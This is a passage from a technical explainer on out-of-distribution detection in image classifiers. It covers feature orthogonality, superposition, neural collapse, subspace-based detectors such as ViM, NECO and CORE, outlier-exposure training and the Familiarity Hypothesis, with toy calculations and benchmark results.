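Gummadi and colleagues therefore include a rotation in their proposition about orthogonal features. They prove that for any collection of orthogonal class vectors, some orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) gives the vectors exclusive sets. The proof rotates each class vector onto its own axis. For example, a clockwise turn of 45 degrees takes (1, 1) to (√2, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, −√2), which have the sets {1} and {2}.

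The rotation weakens the result considerably because, in three or more dimensions, rotation can also make the sets of any two non-orthogonal vectors exclusive, unless the vectors lie on the same line. For a suitable choice of a and b, the angle between (a, b, 0) and either (0, b, a) or (0, −b, a) equals the angle between the original vectors. A rotation can therefore align the original pair with these two vectors, whose sets are exclusive.

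*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the 45-degree rotation in the opposite direction. It starts with two features on separate neurons. After the rotation, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions remain orthogonal and no information is lost. The choice of axes therefore affects which neurons are active but not the angles between directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that an activation function such as the ReLU makes the neuron axes special because it acts on each neuron separately. The last hidden layer in SHELS has a ReLU, so orthogonal signatures there are disjoint on the actual neurons without any rotation, a stronger property than the proposition guarantees.

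### How many classes fit

A layer with n neurons has room for at most n orthogonal classes, whether or not activations can be negative. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives the short proof. Suppose that some weighted sum of orthogonal unit vectors is zero:

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_M w_M = 0

Taking the dot product of both sides with w_j removes every term except a_j, so a_j must be zero. This holds for each j, so the vectors are linearly independent. An n-dimensional space can contain at most n linearly independent vectors.

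There can be far more exclusive classes than orthogonal ones. Mathematicians call a collection of mutually exclusive sets, in which none contains another, an antichain. *On Dedekind's problem, a sparse version of Sperner's theorem* (Jenssen, Malekshahian and Park, 2024) recalls Sperner's 1928 result that the largest antichain on n elements has "n choose ⌊n/2⌋" members, the number of ways to pick half of the elements (rounded down if n is odd).

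| Neurons | Most orthogonal classes | Most mutually exclusive sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 252 |
| 13 | 13 | 1,716 |
| 20 | 20 | 184,756 |

With four neurons, the six exclusive sets are the six possible pairs. Thirteen neurons would be enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes an exclusive set, but orthogonality would need at least 1,000 neurons.

Filling this capacity would make detection difficult. On ten neurons, the only way to get 252 exclusive sets is to use every set of five. Each set then has 25 neighbours that differ from it by one swapped neuron, and with equal activations the cosine between neighbours is 0.8. Also, no exclusive set is left for an unseen class. If the unseen class activates five neurons, its set matches a known one exactly. If it activates more, its set contains a known one, and if it activates fewer, a known set contains it.

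Orthogonal classes can also use up the available space. Ten orthogonal classes on ten ReLU neurons must have one neuron each, so any unseen input that activates a neuron overlaps with a known class. A layer therefore needs spare capacity to keep unseen classes separate from known ones. The SHELS network for FashionMNIST had plenty, but a network with spare capacity does not necessarily use it for unseen inputs.

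### Nearly orthogonal directions

The limit of n applies only to exactly orthogonal vectors. Many more can fit if the cosine between each pair may lie anywhere from −ε to ε, for a small ε. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) quotes a result by Kainen and Kůrková that the maximum number is at least exp(nε²/2). For ε = 0.1, this lower bound is about 28,000 in 2,048 dimensions. In 768 dimensions it is only 46, which is uninformative because 768 exactly orthogonal vectors already exist. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) says that between 1,000 and 100,000 vectors seem achievable in 768 dimensions.

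These counts allow negative entries. Non-negative vectors are harder to keep apart because the products of their entries cannot cancel. If the entries are independent draws from a bell curve with the minus signs removed, two long vectors have a cosine of about 0.64. A deliberate arrangement can make the cosines much smaller. For example, 121 neurons can be placed in a grid of 11 columns and 11 rows, with each class assigned a curve y = a + bx + cx², calculated modulo 11, that activates one neuron in every column. There are 11³ = 1,331 such curves, and any two of them meet in at most two columns. The 121 ReLU neurons can therefore represent 1,331 classes with exclusive sets, and no cosine exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18, if all active neurons are equally strong.

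Elhage and colleagues studied networks that use this extra room, a practice they call superposition. They define a feature as a property of the input, such as fur, which the network represents as a direction that need not coincide with any one neuron. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often present together, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

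The price of superposition is interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so one active feature looks like a weak activation of its neighbours. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit, the Welch bound, on the overlap that must occur when d unit vectors share m dimensions:

largest |cosine| ≥ √[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))]

For 252 directions in ten dimensions, this is 0.31. Interference also adds up. If no two directions have an absolute cosine above 0.1 and ten other features are fully active, their combined effect on an absent feature can reach 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as if that feature were fully present.

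In some cases, interference can hide an unseen class completely. Shi and colleagues consider three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Each feature can be read correctly when it occurs alone, but the three directions add up to zero, so an input with all three at equal strength looks like an input with none. The same cancellation can imitate a known class. Suppose a known class has only the first feature, at strength 1, and an unseen class has the three features at strengths 2, 1 and 1. Its feature vector is

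2w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = w₁ + (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = w₁

This is exactly the feature vector of the known class, so no score computed from it can separate the two.

### From known classes to unseen ones

Gummadi and colleagues expect that spreading the known classes apart maximises the chance that an unseen class has a low cosine with all of them. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez write that separation should encourage unseen classes to have exclusive sets. Both present this as intuition. Neither claim can follow from the geometry of the known classes alone, because orthogonality between two known classes, such as cats and trucks, does not restrict where the network places an unseen class.

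Orthogonality does help with an unseen class that blends two known ones. Let u and v be class signatures of length 1 with cosine ρ, and let the unseen input have the feature vector u + v. Its cosine with each signature is

(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √[(1 + ρ)/2]

An equal blend of two known classes has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each class if the classes are orthogonal. This rises to 0.87 if the cosine similarity between the classes, ρ, is 0.5, and to 0.97 if ρ is 0.9. A blend is therefore clearly different from both classes when they are orthogonal, but looks much like a member of either when they are similar.

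Blending is only one way for a class to be new. Following Tversky, Gummadi and colleagues list three signs of novelty: a known feature is missing, a new feature is present, or features appear in a new combination. We can test these with a layer of five ReLU neurons and two orthogonal known classes, A = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). Neither class uses neuron 5. We assume that each class's weights equal its signature, as SHELS training encourages. The linear score that SHELS uses for detection is then the dot product of the input's feature vector and the class signature. The contrast model counts the neurons active in both the input and the signature, and subtracts half a point for each neuron active in only one of them. The table gives the higher of the two class scores.

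| Input | Feature vector | Linear score | Cosine | Contrast model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of A | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unseen: lacks one feature of A | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Unseen: one feature from A, one from B | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unseen: all features of A and a new one | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.82 | 1.5 |

A threshold of 1.5 on the linear score flags the input with a missing feature and the one that recombines known features. It accepts the input in the last row, whose active set {1, 2, 5} contains A's set {1, 2}. The extra activation has a weight of zero, so the input gets the same score as a typical member of A.

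The furrier dog in the previous section passed as a cat for the same reason. A negative weight on neuron 5 would lower the score, but ordinary training doesn't push the weight below zero. The classification loss updates each weight in proportion to the activation of its input neuron, and no training picture activates neuron 5.

Making the known classes exclusive does not solve the problem, because it does not restrict which features an unseen class can have. Recombination can also produce a superset of a known class's features. For example, an input with all the features of both A and B scores 2 and is accepted as a member of either class.

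The linear score can fail to detect even a missing feature if the remaining one is strong enough. The vector (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) lacks the second feature of A but still scores 2. Its cosine with A is 0.71, so a cosine score would flag it.

The cosine also detects the superset, because the extra activation makes the feature vector longer without increasing its dot product with A. The effect shrinks as classes use more features. If a class has k equally active neurons and the unseen input adds one more of the same strength, the cosine is √[k/(k + 1)], which is 0.82 for two neurons, 0.95 for ten and 0.99 for fifty. At fifty, ordinary variation among known pictures could easily hide the difference. The contrast model always subtracts half a point for the new neuron, but it requires a reliable way to decide which neurons are active.

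### What detection requires

Perfect detection requires a score that ranks every unseen input below every known one. In practice, a detector only has to rank most unseen inputs below most known ones. Neither requirement includes a condition on the angles between known classes.

Known and unseen classes can be separated without orthogonal features. Suppose two known classes have the feature vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4), and an unseen class has (1, 1). All three use both neurons, so no two of their sets of active neurons are exclusive, and the cosine between the known classes is 0.96. The classifier can still tell the known classes apart by checking which neuron is more active. A detector can identify the unseen class by setting any threshold between its norm, about 1.4, and the known classes' norm of 5.

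Orthogonality is not sufficient either. Even if the feature vectors of cats and trucks are orthogonal, a detector cannot separate dogs from cats when the network gives dogs and cats the same feature vector.

Theoretical work on whether OOD detection can be learned points to the same dependence on the unseen class. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that learning it is impossible in several settings, though they note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Errors are unavoidable in general when known and unseen inputs can coincide, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection is not always learnable even when they never do. The training data do not show where unseen inputs will lie. A detector has to accept some region around the training examples to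 recognise new pictures of known classes, and an unseen class may occupy part of that region.

These theorems are not specifically about orthogonal features, but even when the known classes are separated, a detector still needs an assumption about the unseen class. For the linear score with orthogonal classes and non-negative weights, the assumption is that an unseen input will not activate any one known class's features strongly enough to reach that class's threshold, whatever other features it has.

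## The view that unseen inputs fall outside the space of the known classes

A classifier for ten classes needs only about ten directions to tell them apart, while its last hidden layer may have hundreds of neurons. Subspace detectors exploit this difference. Training draws the features of the known classes into a small subspace, but nothing in training pushes unseen classes there, so much of an unseen input's feature vector should fall outside it. This is an assumption about the unseen classes, and it does not follow from orthogonality between known classes. It also requires less of the known classes than orthogonality does, since they may share neurons and lie at any angle to one another as long as they leave most directions free.

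### Neural collapse

The main reason to expect a small subspace is neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported it in 2020 in networks that kept training after they classified every training image correctly. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) describes it as four changes in the last hidden layer. Here μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c, μ_G is the mean feature vector of all training images, and centring a vector means subtracting μ_G.

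1. The features of each class shrink towards μ_c.
2. The centred class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, which makes them a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF).
3. The weights w_c come to point in the same direction as the centred mean of class c.
4. The classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

Complete collapse takes prolonged training, but Liu and Qin observed the trend towards it early on and expect ordinary networks to collapse partially.

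The angle in an ETF follows from the centring. Let u₁, …, u_C be the centred class means scaled to length 1, with the same cosine ρ between every pair. With equally many pictures per class, they add up to zero, so

0 = ‖u₁ + … + u_C‖² = C + C(C − 1)ρ

and ρ = −1/(C − 1). For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, or about −0.11, which is an angle of 96.4 degrees. A squared length cannot be negative, so no arrangement with equal angles can spread the classes further. For 1,000 classes the cosine is −0.001, barely more than a right angle. Because the vectors add up to zero, ten of them occupy only nine dimensions.

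The ETF looks different from the orthogonal signatures that SHELS aims for, but centring turns orthogonal signatures into an ETF. Take C orthogonal vectors e₁, …, e_C of length 1, with mean m. Each has a dot product of 1/C with m, and m has a squared length of 1/C. For two different classes i and j,

(e_i − m) · (e_j − m) = 0 − 1/C − 1/C + 1/C = −1/C

‖e_i − m‖² = 1 − 1/C − 1/C + 1/C = 1 − 1/C

Dividing gives a cosine of −1/(C − 1), exactly that of the ETF. With ten classes the calculation is −0.1/0.9 = −1/9.

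The reverse does not hold, because adding a mean back to an ETF produces orthogonal class means only if that mean has the right length and direction, and none of the four properties determines either. A fully collapsed network can therefore have class means that are far from orthogonal before centring.

### A proposed fifth property

The four properties describe known classes only. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, proposed a fifth, which they call ID/OOD orthogonality. As training continues, the mean feature vector of the OOD data becomes orthogonal to the mean of every known class:

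cos(μ_c, μ_OOD) → 0 for every class c

They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR-10. At regular intervals they measured the average absolute cosine between the class means and the mean of an OOD set, either CIFAR-100 or house numbers. This average fell to low values in both networks, and much lower in the ViT. When they fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet, the average started at or below about 0.2 and decreased only slightly. They attribute the low starting values to the network's earlier training on ImageNet-21K.

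Exact orthogonality is very hard to achieve in a network whose activations cannot be negative, such as ResNet-18, because unseen inputs could never activate a neuron that any known class uses. In a ViT, positive and negative terms in the dot product can cancel, which may be one reason it came closer to orthogonality.

Cancellation also makes the property less informative, because the property describes the OOD mean and may not hold for individual OOD inputs. Suppose two unseen inputs have the feature vectors (3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 1) in the earlier toy network. Their mean, (0, 0, 1), is orthogonal to both the cat and the truck signature. But 95% of each vector's length lies in the plane of the known classes, so a detector that flags large components outside the plane would miss both inputs.

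Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a remark on their main theorem. The theorem concerns the principal subspace, the few directions that hold most of the variation in ID features. They prove that if the class features have collapsed into an ETF and the fifth property holds, the OOD mean has no component in a suitable principal subspace, while known inputs do.

The published proof relies on a lemma that projection keeps orthogonal vectors orthogonal, which is false in general. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but both project to (1, 0) on the first axis. The claim about the OOD mean has a simpler justification. In a fully collapsed network, the principal directions lie in the span of the class means, and a vector orthogonal to every class mean has no component in that span.

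Ben Ammar and colleagues extend the claim from the mean to individual inputs by hypothesizing that OOD data behave like one extra, loosely packed class. In support, they found that the angles between classes stayed nearly equal when they counted the OOD data as an additional class. In their plots of the ViT's two main CIFAR-10 directions, OOD inputs also gather around the origin, away from the known classes. The exception they report is CIFAR-10 as OOD data for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Those inputs looked less like a single loose cluster, which they attribute to the similarity between the two label sets.

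### Four scores from the same geometry

*ViM*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the length of the residual r = h − Ph, where Ph is the projection of h onto the principal subspace. ViM multiplies the residual's length by a constant α to make it comparable to a logit, and treats the result as the logit of an imaginary extra class. Written so that a higher score means "more familiar", the score is

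log Σ_c exp(z_c) − α‖r‖

This is the energy score minus a penalty. Ben Ammar and colleagues describe α as the sum of the maximum logits over the training set, divided by the sum of the residual lengths.

NECO instead measures the share of the vector's length that lies inside the subspace, and multiplies it by the maximum logit:

(‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖) · max_c z_c

The dog picture has an energy score of 3.05 and a maximum logit of 3. Its feature vector has length 5, its projection length 3 and its residual length 4. If training pictures have an average maximum logit of 4 and an average residual length of 0.5, then α is 8. The ViM score is 3.05 − 8 × 4 = −28.95. The NECO share is 3/5 = 0.6, and the full NECO score is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The table adds three other inputs for comparison.

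| Input | Feature vector | ViM | NECO share | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (4, 0, 0) | 4.02 | 1 | 4 |
| Dog | (3, 0, 4) | −28.95 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| Furrier dog | (4, 0, 4) | −27.98 | 0.71 | 2.8 |
| Dog, if no neuron responds to the muzzle | (3, 0, 0) | 3.05 | 1 | 3 |

Both scores flag the furrier dog that SHELS's linear score accepted as a cat, because they also depend on the muzzle neuron. In the last row, nothing falls outside the plane. The dog still scores lower than the cat, but only because it activates the fur neuron more weakly.

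Liu and Qin start from properties 1 and 3 of neural collapse. If h approaches μ_c, and μ_c − μ_G points in the same direction as w_c, then the centred feature vector h − μ_G must also approach the direction of w_c. They prove this and use it to score how closely an input follows the weights of its predicted class:

(h − μ_G) · w_c / ‖h − μ_G‖ + α‖h‖₁

The fraction is the cosine between h − μ_G and w_c, multiplied by the length of w_c. The norm ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations, and α is a small constant. Liu and Qin add the norm because the classes of an ETF must lie some distance from the origin, while training does not push unseen inputs away from it. The detector needs no principal subspace, so it is about as fast as the softmax baseline.

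Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, divide the feature vector differently. They take its component along the weights of the predicted class, w_c, and call the rest the residual:

h_∥ = (h · w_c / ‖w_c‖²) w_c and h_⊥ = h − h_∥

CORE adds two scores after rescaling each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on known data. It uses the energy score to measure confidence, and the cosine between h_⊥ and the average residual direction of the predicted class to measure membership in that class. A picture with a strong cat logit gets a low total if its residual points in an unusual direction for a cat.

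CORE's residual differs from ViM's. ViM measures the length of the component outside a subspace shared by all known classes, and ignores its direction. CORE removes only one direction, so its residual still contains the directions of the other known classes. An input at (3, 2.9, 0) has no ViM residual because it lies in the cat–truck plane, but its CORE residual, (0, 2.9, 0), would be unusual for a cat. CORE can therefore detect some unseen inputs that lie within the space of the known classes.

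The two scores are not guaranteed to fail independently, although Yang and colleagues argue that they should because they use orthogonal parts of the vector. The residual affects the logits of the other classes, and the energy score uses all the logits. Even quantities computed from orthogonal directions can be correlated across images. On known data, the correlation between the scores was low (0.06 to 0.08) in three of five networks but reached 0.32 and 0.49 in the other two.

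### What the post-hoc detectors achieved

When Ben Ammar and colleagues published NECO in 2023, it compared well with other detectors on large transformers. With a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, its average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 27.5%, against 29.5% for ViM and 33.1% for the maximum logit. Its average AUROC was 94.1%, against 93.6% for ViM and 93.0% for the maximum logit.

This result depended on both the projected share and the maximum logit. Without the maximum logit as a factor, NECO's FPR95 was 33.8%, slightly worse than that of the maximum logit alone. The two together did better than either, so the share contains information that the logits lack. On DeiT, a transformer trained partly to imitate another network, the share alone had an average AUROC of only 60%, and the logit factor raised it to 77%. Ben Ammar and colleagues suspect that DeiT's training hindered collapse.

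Ben Ammar and colleagues also chose the subspace in a way that favoured NECO. For each combination of network and OOD set, they used the number of principal directions that gave the lowest FPR95 on that set. With the ViT on ImageNet, the best number was 140 for one OOD set and 490 for another. In practice nobody knows the unseen classes in advance, and NECO's two-point lead over ViM might disappear if the number were chosen without using the OOD sets. They report that performance changes little above a certain dimension, and they suggest keeping enough directions to explain 90% of the variance in the training features.

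These dimensions also do not match the theory. An ETF of ten classes has nine dimensions, but the best subspaces for CIFAR-10 had between 40 and 250. For ImageNet, an ETF of 1,000 classes needs 999 dimensions, but the ViT's features have only 768. The detectors evidently work in networks whose features have not collapsed into an ETF, so their success is not evidence for the full theory.

NECO did poorly when the unseen classes resembled the known ones and the network was small. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, CIFAR-10 as the unseen data and a ResNet-18, its AUROC was 70.3%, compared with 67.6% for ViM and 75.4% for the maximum logit. The length of the residual alone had an AUROC of 46%, slightly worse than guessing, so the unseen pictures did not have larger components outside the principal subspace than the known ones. This contradicts the view's central assumption, at least for this network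 and these classes.

On a ViT, the same pair of datasets gave the opposite result. The residual alone reached 94.6%, NECO 95.2% and the maximum logit 92.8%. The ViT was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K before being trained on CIFAR-100, so it may already have had features for the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10, even though those classes were missing from its final label list.

Liu and Qin compared detectors on OpenOOD, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Their score had an average AUROC of 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and 88.6% on ImageNet. ViM did better on CIFAR-10 (91.9%) but worse on ImageNet (84.4%), and NECO reached 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. Scale, which rescales activations, had the highest AUROC on ImageNet (90.3%) but reached only 86.0% on CIFAR-10. Liu and Qin's score had the highest average over the two benchmarks at 89.5%, ahead of ViM and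 Scale at 88.2% each.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, much of their gain came from the norm, which measures how strongly an input activates the network. Scoring by closeness to the class weights alone gave an average AUROC of 84.4%, and adding the norm raised it by about four points. The improvement was larger on SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD sets, where AUROC rose from 66.8% to 73.9%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are well clustered, the direction of a feature vector was enough, and adding the norm made no difference.

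CORE is the most recent of the four detectors. Yang and colleagues tested it against 16 others on two CIFAR-100 networks and three ImageNet networks, with eight OOD sets for each. The table shows average AUROC.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3% | 77.2% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% | 80.6% |
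| ViM | 80.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 77.4% | 89.6% | 81.6% |
| CORE, residual direction only | 75.3% | 76.3% | 84.3% | 82.3% | 88.2% | 81.3% |
| CORE | 82.1% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.9% |

CORE had the highest overall average of the 17 detectors, and the residual direction contributed most on ImageNet. About 13 training pictures per class were enough to estimate the directions. The class-specific pattern was much clearer in the transformers, where the average gap in cosine between known and OOD inputs was 0.27 for the ViT and 0.33 for the Swin transformer, than in the three convolutional networks, where it was less than 0.09.

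Unseen classes that closely resemble known ones remain difficult to detect. When CIFAR-10 was the unseen data for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, CORE's AUROC was 77.4%, below the 79.2% of the energy score alone, so including the residual made detection worse. Yang and colleagues explain that the residuals of very similar classes can point in the same direction as those of known classes. On SSB-hard, CORE was also worse than energy with a ResNet-50 (67.6% against 70.3%), but better with the Swin transformer (83.1% against 79.1%).

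How a network was trained seems to matter as much as its architecture. ViM had an AUROC of 92.7% on SUN, a set of scene photographs, with the ViT-B/16 that Ben Ammar and colleagues used. It reached 70.4% with the ViT-B/16 used by Yang and colleagues, which had different trained weights and a smaller input size. They estimated ViM's subspace from only 1% of the training images, but using all of them raised its average by less than one point.

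### Training outliers out of the subspace

Post-hoc detectors depend on where a network happens to place unseen inputs. Outlier exposure can change that placement by including stand-in outliers in training. The usual loss, L_OE, encourages the network to assign equal probability to every class for each outlier.

Equal probabilities do not always put an outlier outside the subspace. In the toy network, an outlier at (2, 2, 0) has logits of 2 and 2, and one at (0, 0, 4) has logits of 0 and 0. Both get equal probabilities, but (2, 2, 0) lies in the cat–truck plane and (0, 0, 4) is perpendicular to it. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore add a separation loss for outliers:

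L_sep = (1/C) Σ_c |cos(h, w_c)|

The loss is 0.71 for (2, 2, 0) and zero for (0, 0, 4). A clustering loss, L_clu = −cos(h, w_y), pulls each known picture towards the weights of its true class y. The full training loss is

L = L_CE + L_clu + 0.5 L_OE + L_sep

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss. The first two terms apply to known pictures and draw them into the span of the class weights. The last two apply to outliers, and L_sep pushes them out of that span.

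In a fully collapsed network, however, L_OE would already have this effect. The class weights then form an ETF and add up to zero. Suppose the constants b_c are equal and an outlier has the same dot product k with every class's weights. Adding these up gives

Ck = h · (w₁ + … + w_C) = 0

so k is zero and the outlier is perpendicular to all the class weights. By this calculation, L_sep can help only to the extent that collapse is incomplete or the outliers' probabilities are not yet equal.

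Wu and colleagues report measurements that fit this view. They projected features onto the span of the class weights and measured the error. In an ordinary network, the average error was 0.19 for known pictures and 0.32 for unseen test inputs, a gap of 0.13. Standard outlier exposure widened the gap to 0.42, and the new losses brought it only to 0.43. The new losses had more effect on the cosine between unseen inputs and the weights of their predicted class, reducing it from 0.32 with standard outlier exposure to almost exactly zero, but L_sep minimises this same quantity. When measured against class means instead of weights, the cosine fell from 0.49 to 0.31, so the unseen inputs were still not orthogonal to the known classes.

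In their CIFAR experiments, Wu and colleagues used a WideResNet-40-2, with 300,000 pictures from a large web collection as outliers. They fine-tuned the network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and added the new losses halfway through. Their detection score is the maximum softmax probability plus the average absolute cosine with the class weights, although the softmax probability alone did almost as well. The table shows the results for each combination of losses, averaged over five test sets.

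| Losses added to classification | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.4% | 99.0% | 37.8% | 92.2% |
| With clustering | 3.6% | 99.0% | 39.9% | 91.2% |
| With separation | 2.7% | 99.0% | 33.3% | 93.4% |
| With both | 2.5% | 98.9% | 29.5% | 94.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the orthogonality term alone lowered FPR95 by 4.5 points and raised AUROC by 1.2. On CIFAR-10, where there was little room for improvement, it lowered FPR95 by 0.7 points and left AUROC unchanged. Clustering alone made detection worse, but it helped when combined with separation. Together they consistently improved detection on CIFAR-100 over five repetitions, with an average FPR95 of 29.5%, compared with 36.3% for standard outlier exposure.

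Wu and colleagues also tried pushing outliers away from the class weights by ordinary distance instead of by angle. On CIFAR-100 this gave an FPR95 of 43.2%, worse than standard outlier exposure. Distance alone was not enough, since a feature can move far from the known classes without leaving their subspace.

The method needs directions in feature space that are orthogonal to all the class weights. With 64 neurons and 100 classes, the weights can span the whole space and leave no such direction. In such a network, the new losses lowered FPR95 only from 46.4% to 44.3% and left AUROC at about 89%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they reduced FPR95 by 2.9 points in a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer, and by 0.6 points in a ViT-B/16, which has 768. Accuracy on the known classes did not fall in either network.

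Enforcing separation helped little when the known and unseen classes were similar. With CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unseen, FPR95 improved from 25.1% to 24.6%, but AUROC fell from 94.9% to 94.7%.

### Learning a subspace for each side

Wu and colleagues define the known subspace by the class weights and leave the outliers free to go anywhere outside it. RecOE, the method in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, learns both subspaces along with the network. The columns of a matrix U_in are perpendicular unit vectors that span the known subspace, and those of U_aux span the outlier subspace. For a feature vector h, scaled to length 1 and centred on the mean for the subspace in question, the reconstruction errors are

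E_in = ‖h − U_in U_inᵀ h‖² and E_aux = ‖h − U_aux U_auxᵀ h‖²

The detection score is E_aux − E_in, which is high for inputs that the known subspace describes better than the auxiliary subspace does. If we ignore centring in the toy network, and U_in spans the fur and wheel neurons while U_aux spans the muzzle neuron, the dog's scaled vector of (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives an E_in of 0.64, an E_aux of 0.36 and a score of −0.28. A typical cat has an E_in of 0 and an E_aux of 1, so its score is 1.

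Three losses shape the subspaces:

- L_fit adds up E_in over known pictures and E_aux over outliers, so that each subspace describes its own data well.
- L_sep adds up max(0, m − E_aux) over known pictures and max(0, m − E_in) over outliers, which penalises any input that the wrong subspace describes with an error below a margin m.
- L_ortho = ‖U_inᵀ U_aux‖² adds up the squared dot products between the directions of the two subspaces. It is zero when they are orthogonal.

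The total loss is L_CE + γ(L_fit + L_sep + βL_ortho), where γ and β are weights. Training starts with half of the directions in each subspace and adds the rest in stages.

The experiments used a WideResNet-40-2 for CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as outliers, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with outliers from ImageNet-21K. They included a rerun of Wu and colleagues' method under the same conditions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
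|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 13.8% | 97.5% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | 9.0% | 95.4% | 60.2% | 83.3% |
| RecOE | 4.4% | 98.7% | 36.3% | 91.1% |

RecOE has a large lead on ImageNet, but its performance depends very little on orthogonality between the subspaces. On CIFAR-10, removing L_ortho raised FPR95 only from 4.4% to 4.8% and lowered AUROC from 98.7% to 98.4%. The change in FPR95 was smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.8 points). Without L_fit, FPR95 rose to 14.9%, and without L_sep it rose to 29.2%. Penalising individual images that fit the wrong subspace therefore helped far more than penalising overlap between the subspaces.

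The outlier subspace was not essential either. On ImageNet, a version trained and tested with only the known subspace had an FPR95 of 38.2%, compared with 36.3% for the full method, whose results varied by about two points between runs. Geometry may explain part of this. If the two subspaces are orthogonal, together fill the feature space and use the same centre, the two errors of a unit-length vector add up to 1. The score is then 1 − 2E_in, so the outlier subspace adds no information. In the toy example, 1 − 2 × 0.64 gives the dog's score of −0.28.

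Much of the detection performance also did not require changing the features. Learning only the two subspaces, with the ImageNet network frozen, gave an FPR95 of 46.8%, compared with 61.9% for standard outlier exposure. Training the whole network as well lowered FPR95 by another ten points.

Like other outlier exposure methods, RecOE depends on how well the stand-in outliers represent the unseen classes. One test used 100 ImageNet classes as known classes and 800 others as outliers. Compared with standard outlier exposure, RecOE lowered FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6%, but it also lowered AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%. It accepted fewer unseen inputs at the 95% threshold but ranked known inputs above unseen ones less reliably overall.

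## The view that weaker activation of familiar features is enough

If no neuron responded to the toy dog's muzzle, ViM and NECO would detect nothing outside the cat–truck plane. The only sign that the dog isn't a cat would be a fur activation of 3, compared with 4 for a typical cat. Some researchers think such differences explain most of what successful detectors do.

### The Familiarity Hypothesis

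Dietterich and Guyer named this idea the Familiarity Hypothesis in 2022. It holds that detectors using the maximum logit succeed mainly because objects from unseen classes lack features the network has learned, and that the presence of new features contributes little.

Dietterich and Guyer start by contrasting neural networks with older outlier detection. In a well-known dataset of iris measurements, a detector trained only on the species versicolor and virginica can easily flag a setosa, because its petals are much shorter. A botanist chose petal length as a feature in advance, and it can describe any iris. A neural network instead learns its features from the known classes, so it may have none that describes what is distinctive about an unseen class. They compare this to a 1970 experiment in which kittens that grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal stripes were later almost blind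 to lines in the other direction.

Suppose each neuron responds to some visual pattern, and each class has positive weights for the patterns its members usually show. An unseen object shows fewer of any known class's patterns than members of that class do. Each logit then has fewer positive terms, so the largest logit is lower than it would be for an object from a known class.

Dietterich and Guyer first looked at how many neurons respond strongly. They trained a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On average, pictures of the known classes produced an activation above 1 in about ten neurons, and pictures of the other four classes did so in about six. The unseen classes activated fewer neurons at every threshold except the lowest. This fits a 2021 finding by Vaze and colleagues that a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes gives the remaining classes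 much shorter feature vectors.

Fewer strong activations could also come from differences in the background, so Dietterich and Guyer ran a second experiment to find out which neurons respond to the object itself. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC, which includes object outlines, and treated eight classes as known and seven as unseen. They blurred the object in a copy of each known-class picture and left the rest unchanged. If blurring lowers a neuron's activation, the neuron responds to something in the object, and if blurring raises it, the object normally suppresses the neuron.

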